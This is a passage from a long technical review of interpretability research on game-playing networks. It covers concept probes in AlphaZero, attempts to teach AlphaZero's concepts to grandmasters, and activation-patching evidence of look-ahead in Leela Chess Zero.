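The network still uses material after the material score begins to fade from the later layers. The piece counts reach their conventional weights in the value regression only after 128,000 steps, when the fading has already begun, and the network's evaluation still follows material closely. Perhaps the later layers have combined material with other considerations, so that a weighted sum can no longer separate it. Imbalance also fades, but its weight in the value regression is close to zero, so the network may have stopped using it.

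The fading may also reflect the role of the later layers. In their study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that can win the game at once are best decoded from the final layers, and patterns that pay off later from the middle layers. They think McGrath and colleagues' chess results show something similar, with check clearest in the higher layers and imbalance in the lower ones. They suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they have tested. Immediate wins may take more layers to recognise because they depend on the whole board, and they may also appear late because they bear directly on the next move, which the network has to output at its end.

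Many scores level off around the tenth of the twenty layers, so McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts help explain only the earlier part of the network. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing things for which the team had no concept. Probes for known concepts can't show which, and the team called for new ways of discovering concepts. Schut and colleagues, who later searched AlphaZero for concepts beyond human knowledge, similarly note that studying a machine through human concepts limits what one can discover in it.

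This weakness would matter more outside games. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the study as a significant improvement in interpreting systems trained by reinforcement learning, but raises the concern that the method relies on concepts that programmers can write down exactly, which nobody can do reliably in fuzzier domains.

### Whether AlphaZero uses the concepts

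McGrath and colleagues say that their methods show correlation, not causation. Some concept-based methods test causes, but they require a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, and the team preferred not to assume one that might misrepresent how the network works. That is a fair reason for a first study of an unfamiliar network, but the study leaves open whether any of AlphaZero's play depends on the directions the probes found.

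*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings had only about 12 per cent in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. Most of what the probe relied on therefore mattered little to the model, although some of it was important. Similarly, probe scores alone cannot show how much AlphaZero relies on what a king safety probe detects.

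Unlike the chess study, the Hex study also examined play. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. One of the first patterns new players learn is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. Filling either cell would connect the pieces, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other.

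Lovering and colleagues studied nine such concepts at 21 stages in the training of an AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 board. Their probes beat the scrambled-board control on most of the concepts, but by a smaller margin for long-term patterns than for patterns that win at once. By the end of training, the program could also use every pattern that helps a player to connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests, and the probes for these cells were also less accurate. Training rewards only winning, so it doesn't penalize a wasted move when the game is already decided, though a human player would call this a gap in the program's understanding.

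Decodability and successful play needn't be connected. Play began to improve before probe accuracy did, so for a while the program could play a bridge correctly although the probes could hardly find bridges in its network. It seems that the search discovered the patterns first and that the network absorbed them later, as training pushed its move probabilities towards those of the search. The researchers concede that the program could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by using a single, broader idea, which is to interrupt a chain with which the opponent is about to win. They answer that the program did somewhat better with some patterns than with others, which suggests that the particular pattern matters.

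The Hex study also eases the concern that AlphaZero's chess network owes its concepts partly to its grid-like layout. The Hex network receives its board as a flat list of cells, with no indication of which are neighbours. It learned the neighbours from self-play almost perfectly by about three-quarters of the way through training, so at least in Hex the network didn't need built-in geometry.

### Engine formulas and human concepts

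Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied similar methods to Stockfish itself. Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to score positions with a small neural network instead of the handwritten formula, which makes it considerably stronger. Version 14.1 contains both, so they could compare the two within one program, using 100,000 positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program.

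The network and the formula give the pieces roughly the same values but otherwise differ a good deal. A weighted sum of the formula's 13 concepts explains less than half of the variation in the network's scores. Pálsson and Björnsson calculated how much each concept adds to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts. By this measure, king safety contributed less than a quarter as much to the network's score as to the formula's.

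Pálsson and Björnsson infer that the network has learned a better way to evaluate king safety than the formula, although these numbers alone might suggest that it neglects the king. They examined by hand positions where the network and the formula disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluations were more realistic about whether the attack would lead anywhere.

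If so, the network represents what players mean by "king safety" but not the version in Stockfish's code, and a probe for Stockfish's version will understate how well the network represents the concept. AlphaZero's score for threats may have declined for a similar reason, if its representation of threats improved until it no longer resembled Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 so that readers could relate their results to an earlier book about AlphaZero's games. Stockfish 8 works well as a known standard for measuring agreement, but it is weaker than AlphaZero, so a perfect match would have been a bad sign for the network.

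Using concepts from Stockfish's formula also biases the test towards the convergence explanation. Stockfish's programmers kept the features that helped the engine to win, and another strong player would probably need the same concepts. Finding many of them in AlphaZero therefore shows little about whether it learned human concepts that don't help a player to win, and the dead cells in Hex suggest that a network trained by self-play may not learn those well.

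Pálsson and Björnsson also probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to decode after the hidden layer, but by very different amounts. The score for "winnable", which allows for endings that are hard to win despite extra material, more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely improved. They didn't probe deeper layers because those compress the information heavily and split into eight branches according to how many pieces remain.

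Stockfish's network also recognised forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, without any search. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath and colleagues attribute such look-ahead abilities in AlphaZero to its learning to choose moves and judge positions at the same time. Stockfish's network only judges positions, so learning to choose moves can't be necessary for these abilities.

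### Positions from human games

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions from human games, which, as Lovering and colleagues point out, are unlike the self-play games it trained on. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their own artificial Hex boards might never occur in self-play either. Using human games could bias the AlphaZero results in either direction. A probe may do worse because the positions differ from those the network trained on, or better because people tend to play in ways that make concepts occur together. Players who castle early, for example, often have a safe king and active rooks at once, so a probe for one could rely on signs of the other.

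Taking the positions from self-play avoids the problem. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) does this for networks trained on smaller versions of chess, mainly because no archive of human games exists for them. Its probes use 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept, all from games between saved copies of the networks. McGrath and colleagues say that releasing AlphaZero's weights would be technically infeasible, so only DeepMind can repeat the measurements on self-play positions or run the missing causal tests. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) therefore applies McGrath and colleagues' probing method to the networks of Leela Chess Zero, which anyone can download and alter.

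## AlphaZero's concepts taught to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but their probes couldn't show whether the network also holds chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding such knowledge and tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best grandmasters. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson than before. Because the study was small and had no control group, it is stronger evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's play in general than that these four learned the particular concepts found in its network.

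In the journal version, Schut and colleagues picture machine knowledge and human knowledge as two overlapping circles. Probes for human concepts explore only the overlap, and the researchers wanted the machine knowledge outside it. Their standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and turned out to be very strong.

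"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap: Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" uses "superhuman knowledge" broadly, to cover both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. The term excludes only advantages that come purely from computing power. A familiar idea used in an unfamiliar way can therefore count, so the claim that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge is easier to support than it may sound.

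### Finding a direction behind a plan

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that has to be useful for some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. They looked at sequences of moves instead of single positions because they were interested in concepts that lead to plans.

They began with AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search explores many possible lines of play and ends up preferring one. The researchers compared this line with another that the search had rated lower or visited less. They ignored pairs that came out nearly equal, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They then recorded the network's activations after each move, z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the inferior one, and looked for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that

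v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Keeping ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, small is meant to remove whatever is irrelevant to the concept. A vector of all zeros also satisfies the conditions as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the margin is 1. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the inferior line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The vector (0.5, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the inferior line scores of 0.5 and 1, so it meets the margin at both steps. The vector (0.6, 0.1) also meets it, with gaps of 1.1 and 1.3. The method picks the first vector because its entries add up to 0.5 rather than 0.7, and that vector gives the second activation no weight.

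A plan may also be good because it prevents something. If the preferred line avoids losing a piece, for example, the concept is more present in the inferior line, so the researchers reverse the inequality.

One pair of lines constrains the vector only loosely, so Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branch off later. One might depart from AlphaZero's plan at the first move, another at the second, and so on. Each line adds further conditions, which they hoped would reduce noise and make the vector less likely to mix several concepts.

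To find positions where advanced knowledge was likely to matter, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points. The stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the two versions disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice in these positions is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

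The method can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. It also looks for one concept behind each plan, though the researchers acknowledge that a plan may depend on several.

### Teaching the concepts to a weaker network

Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 activations each. A few lines of play impose few conditions by comparison, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if the plan contains no idea that applies elsewhere. The researchers therefore kept a vector only if they could use it to teach another network.

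For each vector, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are additional positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line above an inferior one at every step. If the vector represents a real concept, practice on some of its prototypes should help with the others.

The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, which could already play chess but didn't yet seem to know the concept. To choose it, the researchers checked how often each saved copy's favourite move matched that of the fully trained network on the concept's prototypes. They took the latest copy that agreed less than 20 per cent of the time. They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities by lowering the loss

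Σ πₜ log(πₜ / πₛ)

where πₜ is the probability that the teacher gives to a move and πₛ is the student's. If the teacher gives two moves 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It falls to zero when they agree exactly. Finally, the researchers measured how often the two networks chose the same move in the test positions.

Because a weak network might improve after almost any lesson from a strong one, Schut and colleagues trained a control group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's play as the answer. The students trained on prototypes did much better than the control group on unseen prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small set of training prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

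However, the prototype lessons also worked better than the random lessons when the test used random positions, so at least part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may have been more instructive positions, in which case good results on them don't prove that a student had learned one particular idea.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, rather than to students failing to learn the concepts. Many vectors may have dropped out because no copy of AlphaZero met the rule, for instance if even early copies found most of the moves.

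### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A concept that a network can learn may already be familiar to every strong player. To look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions from grandmasters' games as a stand-in for human knowledge. They ran 17,184 of these positions and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the ranks of the two sets of activations.

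Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the same line, so together they have rank 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the rank to 2. Schut and colleagues treat rank informally as an indication of how many concepts the games contain. They obtained these values:

| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
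| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last in the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, which serves the choice of move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than the human games, so they must contain directions that the human games lack. The difference in rank doesn't rule out directions found only in the human games. The researchers looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where this difference is largest.

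Schut and colleagues reject the explanation that AlphaZero's games have a higher rank because their positions are more varied, since the rank of the input is slightly lower for those games. But input rank is a crude measure of variety, because two collections of games can span the same number of input dimensions and still combine the pieces very differently. The sample was large enough that its size did not cap the ranks, though more positions might have raised either of them.

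The researchers then gave every remaining vector v a novelty score. They found the combination of k basis directions from human games that was closest to v, then did the same with k basis directions from AlphaZero's games. The score is the squared error of the human fit minus that of the AlphaZero fit. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the closest match is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is positive because AlphaZero's direction fits this vector better.

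Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

People may already know a concept that has a positive score, because the score is based only on AlphaZero's responses to two collections of games. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in grandmaster games because good opponents avoid it. Conversely, if AlphaZero responds to an opportunity that both players in a human game overlooked, its response is counted as human knowledge. AlphaZero also trained on self-play, so it may draw finer distinctions among self-play positions, whatever human players know.

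The filter may also be biased towards novelty, because the vectors come from AlphaZero's games and the directions in those games probably fit them somewhat better. Applying the same procedure to ideas from chess textbooks and counting how many come out as new would help test this. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty for people is partly subjective. They preferred a numerical score because any description of a concept has to use existing words, which will make it resemble something familiar. A really new concept might need a new word, and other researchers have tried introducing new words with language models.

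### The lesson and the scores

The four players, who are anonymous in the study, are all current or former world champions and rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose players at this level because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn the concepts. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all.

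The experiment had three phases. First, the players tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept. Each puzzle was a prototype with AlphaZero's move hidden. They then saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase. The players received no verbal explanation of the concepts and weren't told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

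| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's result is slightly inconsistent. The preprint gives a final score of 44 per cent, and the journal version reports a rise of 6 percentage points. Both fit 7 correct answers out of 16, but the journal prints 7 out of 15. With 16 puzzles the total would be 24 of 52, or 46 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

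The small sample matters more. If every puzzle were an independent trial, the rise of 22 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 points. But the answers come from only four players and cover only 13 concepts, so the result is less certain than that. The first player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted the average) of 0.12. This seems too small, because even the most uniform set of changes that fits their counts would give a standard error of about 0.32. With that figure, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so the correction makes the evidence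 considerably weaker but doesn't remove the effect. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

For one concept, the grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before the lesson and 2 of 4 afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster played White's bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. In its main line, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

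Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it leaves the king more exposed, though White appears to have wasted a move. The exposed king allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. First Black castles, and exchanges on d4 leave White's queen on that square. When Black moves a knight to g4, White takes it with a pawn instead of saving the queen. A black bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6, with no immediate checkmate or win of material in return. White then continues developing. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with Black's pawn on h6 and would be lost if the pawn were not on that square.

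Strong players often provoke weaknesses in the opponent's position, and they sometimes sacrifice the queen, although usually for an immediate gain. The way AlphaZero combined these two ideas in this line surprised the grandmaster.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Several moves later AlphaZero offers a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though White's king on b1 needs that pawn for shelter. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn push "is not natural".

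Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept behind the two puzzles is to use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this may not capture the concept fully and that what the puzzles have in common isn't obvious. They also drew a graph of how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts, taking into account how often the concepts occur together. The graph links the concept to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links are plausible but would fit many chess plans.

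The concept therefore does poorly on the describable measure, even if it is teachable. Chess coaches often teach a theme by giving students several puzzles on it, and a player may learn to recognise a type of position without being able to define it. But without a good description, it is hard to check whether the player learned AlphaZero's concept or something that only overlaps with it.

### Concepts that players did not learn

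In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also discuss a concept that the player did not learn, which the journal version leaves out of its main text. Every concept in the experiment had already passed the teachability filter, so passing it did not guarantee that the player would learn the concept. A student network can adjust millions of weights over 50 passes through the prototypes, whereas a grandmaster sees four examples and has limited time.

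With four puzzles per concept, though, it's hard to tell which concepts the players learned. A player who learns a concept well enough to solve half of its puzzles on average will still solve no more than one out of four about 31 per cent of the time. A player who learns nothing and has a 25 per cent chance on every puzzle will go from none correct to at least two correct about 8 per cent of the time, which is about once across 13 concepts on average. Luck could therefore explain the move from 0 to 2 in the queen sacrifice example, as well as some of the failures.

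The 13 concepts also aren't a representative sample of AlphaZero's concepts. They come from the vectors that passed both filters, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, and one of those filters selects concepts that a network can learn from a few examples. Even if the players had learned all 13, this would show little about how much of the network's knowledge people can learn, because a large amount of it could be impossible to teach with a short set of puzzles.

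### Other reasons the scores might rise

The study had no control group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson. Assigning the puzzles at random prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with 12 to 16 puzzles per player in each phase, one set may still have been easier by chance.

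The players may also have learned what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen natural moves turn out to be wrong, a strong player could start looking for quiet or strange ones without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming may explain part of the result, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. But players this strong may also need very few examples to notice that the obvious move is usually wrong.

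A second group could have studied the same number of random positions from AlphaZero's games, with its solutions, before taking the same final test. The researchers used this control for the student networks and found that part of the benefit of the prototypes was general. World champions are hard to recruit, but even without a second group, the same four players could have taken a final test that mixed puzzles for the concepts they had studied with puzzles for other concepts. If the lesson taught specific concepts, their scores should have risen more on the puzzles for the concepts they had studied.

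Another difficulty is that a player's score measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't the same as good chess when a position has several good moves. In McGrath and colleagues' study, four training runs of AlphaZero differed strongly in their choice of Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez. If some puzzles are like that, a player could lose a point for a good move, or gain one by learning which good move AlphaZero plays. Having another strong engine evaluate the players' moves would show how much their play had improved.

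Even a well-controlled result would not show whether AlphaZero uses the directions that the method found. The researchers used the vectors only to choose positions, and the students and grandmasters learned from those positions and AlphaZero's moves. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, which includes the chess study, Schut (2025) divides this kind of research into four stages: deciding what an explanation should achieve, locating the knowledge, verifying that it influences the model's behaviour, and translating it into a form that people understand. Teaching belongs to the fourth stage. Verification, the third stage, requires evidence about the model itself, such as a steering experiment in which strengthening the vector makes the network more likely to choose the associated plan.

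### What Go players learned without looking inside

People can also learn from a program by studying its moves. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to judge the quality of each move, and found that players' decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

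This study is far larger than the one with four grandmasters and uses real games, but it has some of the same weaknesses. It has no comparison group of professionals who played in the same years without access to the programs. As before, a program judges the play, so some of the improvement may consist of players copying moves that programs rate highly. Still, the study makes it very plausible that experts can learn from a system that plays better than they do.

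Go players could study the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning without knowing anything about activations, so learning from the programs doesn't show that anyone can read the networks. AlphaGo also didn't learn only from self-play, because its developers first trained it on human games.

Schut and colleagues note that people mostly use chess engines to evaluate particular positions or moves. People have also found patterns in AlphaZero's games by hand, and the book *Game Changer* includes some of them. The new method groups positions automatically by the network's internal activity, which might reveal connections that a person reading through the games would miss. To show that this helps, researchers would have to compare it with spending the same amount of time on ordinary study of AlphaZero's games.

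### New concepts or known concepts with new weights

Schut and colleagues suggest in their preprint that AlphaZero may weigh known concepts differently than people do. In the journal version, they similarly write that human players learn to expect certain concepts to matter in certain positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share those expectations. For instance, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

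Different weights can produce a surprising move without any new concept. Suppose a player scores positions as material plus 2 times the strength of the attack, while a program uses material plus 4 times the strength of the attack. A queen sacrifice loses 3 points of material and strengthens the attack by 1. The player calculates −3 + 2 = −1 and rejects it. The program calculates −3 + 4 = 1 and plays it. Both use the same two concepts, and a player who knows the weights can easily understand the program's choice.

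One of the study's examples fits this description. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, which is familiar to grandmasters. Using it here seems unusual because it relieves the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to respond.

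The method can't easily tell new concepts from new combinations of old ones. If one direction in the network stands for space and another for recapturing pieces, the search for vectors could return their sum as a single concept. The novelty filter should catch some of these combinations, because human games that cover both directions also cover their sum. But a vector passes if AlphaZero's games fit it even slightly better than human games do, so other combinations may get through.

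The players may also choose different moves from AlphaZero for practical reasons. AlphaZero is trained to find the best move against its own strong play. A person may prefer a position that is easier to handle when tired or short of time, or one that is awkward for a particular opponent. A grandmaster who rejects AlphaZero's plan might understand it but consider it impractical.

How readable AlphaZero is depends on which explanation is right. If it mostly gives new weights to known concepts, people could describe much of its knowledge in words they already have, even though nobody taught it those concepts. This would support the convergence view. If its concepts are new, even good probes for human concepts will miss them, and people will have to learn them before they can describe the network. That would be closer to Olah's guess that strong networks develop useful concepts that take people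 more and more work to learn.

One could test whether a concept is new by predicting AlphaZero's choices in the concept's prototypes from known concepts alone, with the weight of each known concept free to vary. If the predictions hold up on new prototypes, a new concept isn't needed to explain the choices. If they fail, the concept may be new, or the list of known concepts may be incomplete. The prototypes from the human experiment are public, but without access to AlphaZero, outside researchers would have to run most such tests on another network.

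## Features and look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Volunteers' computers generate its training games, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* describes. Because the networks are public, researchers have run the causal tests that the AlphaZero studies lack. They have found good evidence that Leela's network uses information about moves later in a line, and they have also found many features that people can describe. It is much less clear how much of the network those features account for.

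Newer Leela networks are transformers. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of activations at every layer, just as each token does in a language model. In each layer, attention heads pass information between squares, and then a small network called an MLP processes each square separately. The network scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square).

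The studies below mostly examine the network alone, which picks a move without any search. Even so, a bot that used only a Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

### How the networks learned

Most of these studies use a network called T82. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), its developers used supervised learning to train it to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela network, rather than training it on its own games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) and *Chessformer* (2026) describe the same approach for related networks. Generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, since the search typically needs hundreds of network evaluations per position, so the developers reused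 games from an older self-play run.

No person chose the moves in this data, so T82, like the self-play networks, learned without human moves. But it learned by prediction, as a language model does, which makes it a useful intermediate case. If T82 is readable, a network can be readable without training on human data or learning from its own games.

People gave T82 more help than they gave AlphaZero. Its input marks, for every pair of squares, whether some type of piece could move from one to the other on an empty board. Features that follow how pieces move are therefore less surprising in T82 than they would be in a network that had to learn this geometry.

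### Swapping activations between positions

Jenner and colleagues tested whether T82 looks ahead to its later moves when it chooses the next one. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They kept only the puzzles that T82 solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. They also removed those that a much smaller network could solve, because they might not require look-ahead. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

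In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's moves separately. If T82 finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move to h4 before it selects the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a second version of each position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece, so that T82 no longer favoured the winning move. They picked a change that hardly affected the smaller network, so that only the stronger network would detect the difference. Then they ran T82 on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the winning move became much less probable, that square must have held information the network needed.

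They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's target and the altered square. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

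The important square changes across layers. In the example, it is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Much of the transfer from h4 to g6 seems to go through one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one number that controls how much information this head passes from the third move's target square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such numbers for each position.

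Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The researchers inspected the network's 360 heads and found 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then took puzzles with more than three moves and blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move, so that these heads could not pass on information from that move's target square. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads do well on both the describable and the causal measures, though the input's information about piece movement may have made them easier to learn.

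A probe on T82's activations predicted the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. McGrath and colleagues' mate-threat probes gave only suggestive evidence of look-ahead in AlphaZero, whereas the patching results show that T82 uses information about future moves.

The choice of puzzles favours this result, however. All have one clear line of play, and T82 solves all of them. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, and they don't have a full description of how it does so.

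### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square matters in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh is weaker, though a probe still predicts its target square better from T82 than from a random network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the target squares of these later moves.

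Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which T82 gave each of two good first moves a probability of about a half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network evaluates two lines at once, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The main head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's target square and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head seems to take over in some longer lines that don't end in mate. A collection of learned patterns might well have this division, which a general planning procedure wouldn't obviously need. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether T82 plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. Either way, the network represents and uses later moves, and people can read this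 information from it.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Knowing that a network looks ahead is not enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) skipped all of T82's layers after a given point and sent the activations straight to the part that outputs moves. They repeated this at every layer to see which move ranked first at each stage. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

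Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still had information about the winning line, and this information still raised the probability of the winning move. But 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network's final choice was a quiet move.

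Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety explained the forgotten puzzles. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten concepts, as McGrath and colleagues had, to calculate how each layer's favoured moves would change the position. Early and middle layers tended to favour threats against the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king. They then steered the activations at the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

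This is causal evidence that a concept from Stockfish's code corresponds to something that influences a self-play network's moves. It is weaker evidence about why the network drops each solution. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore solutions that earlier layers had found. It may have made the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles. Steering with some other concepts also helped, though less.

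The safety preference is probably useful in ordinary games. T82's rating was 1670 when Sandmann and colleagues read its move from the second-to-last layer and 2268 with the last layer included, so the layer in which most of the solutions disappear also greatly improves play. The training method did not favour the mistakes. When the researchers ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would understand part of the network correctly but would still mispredict its move on these puzzles.

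### Features in every layer

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose in advance what to look for, such as a future move or king safety. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features without using labels, with tools developed for language models. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that also comes from AlphaZero-style self-play. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles.

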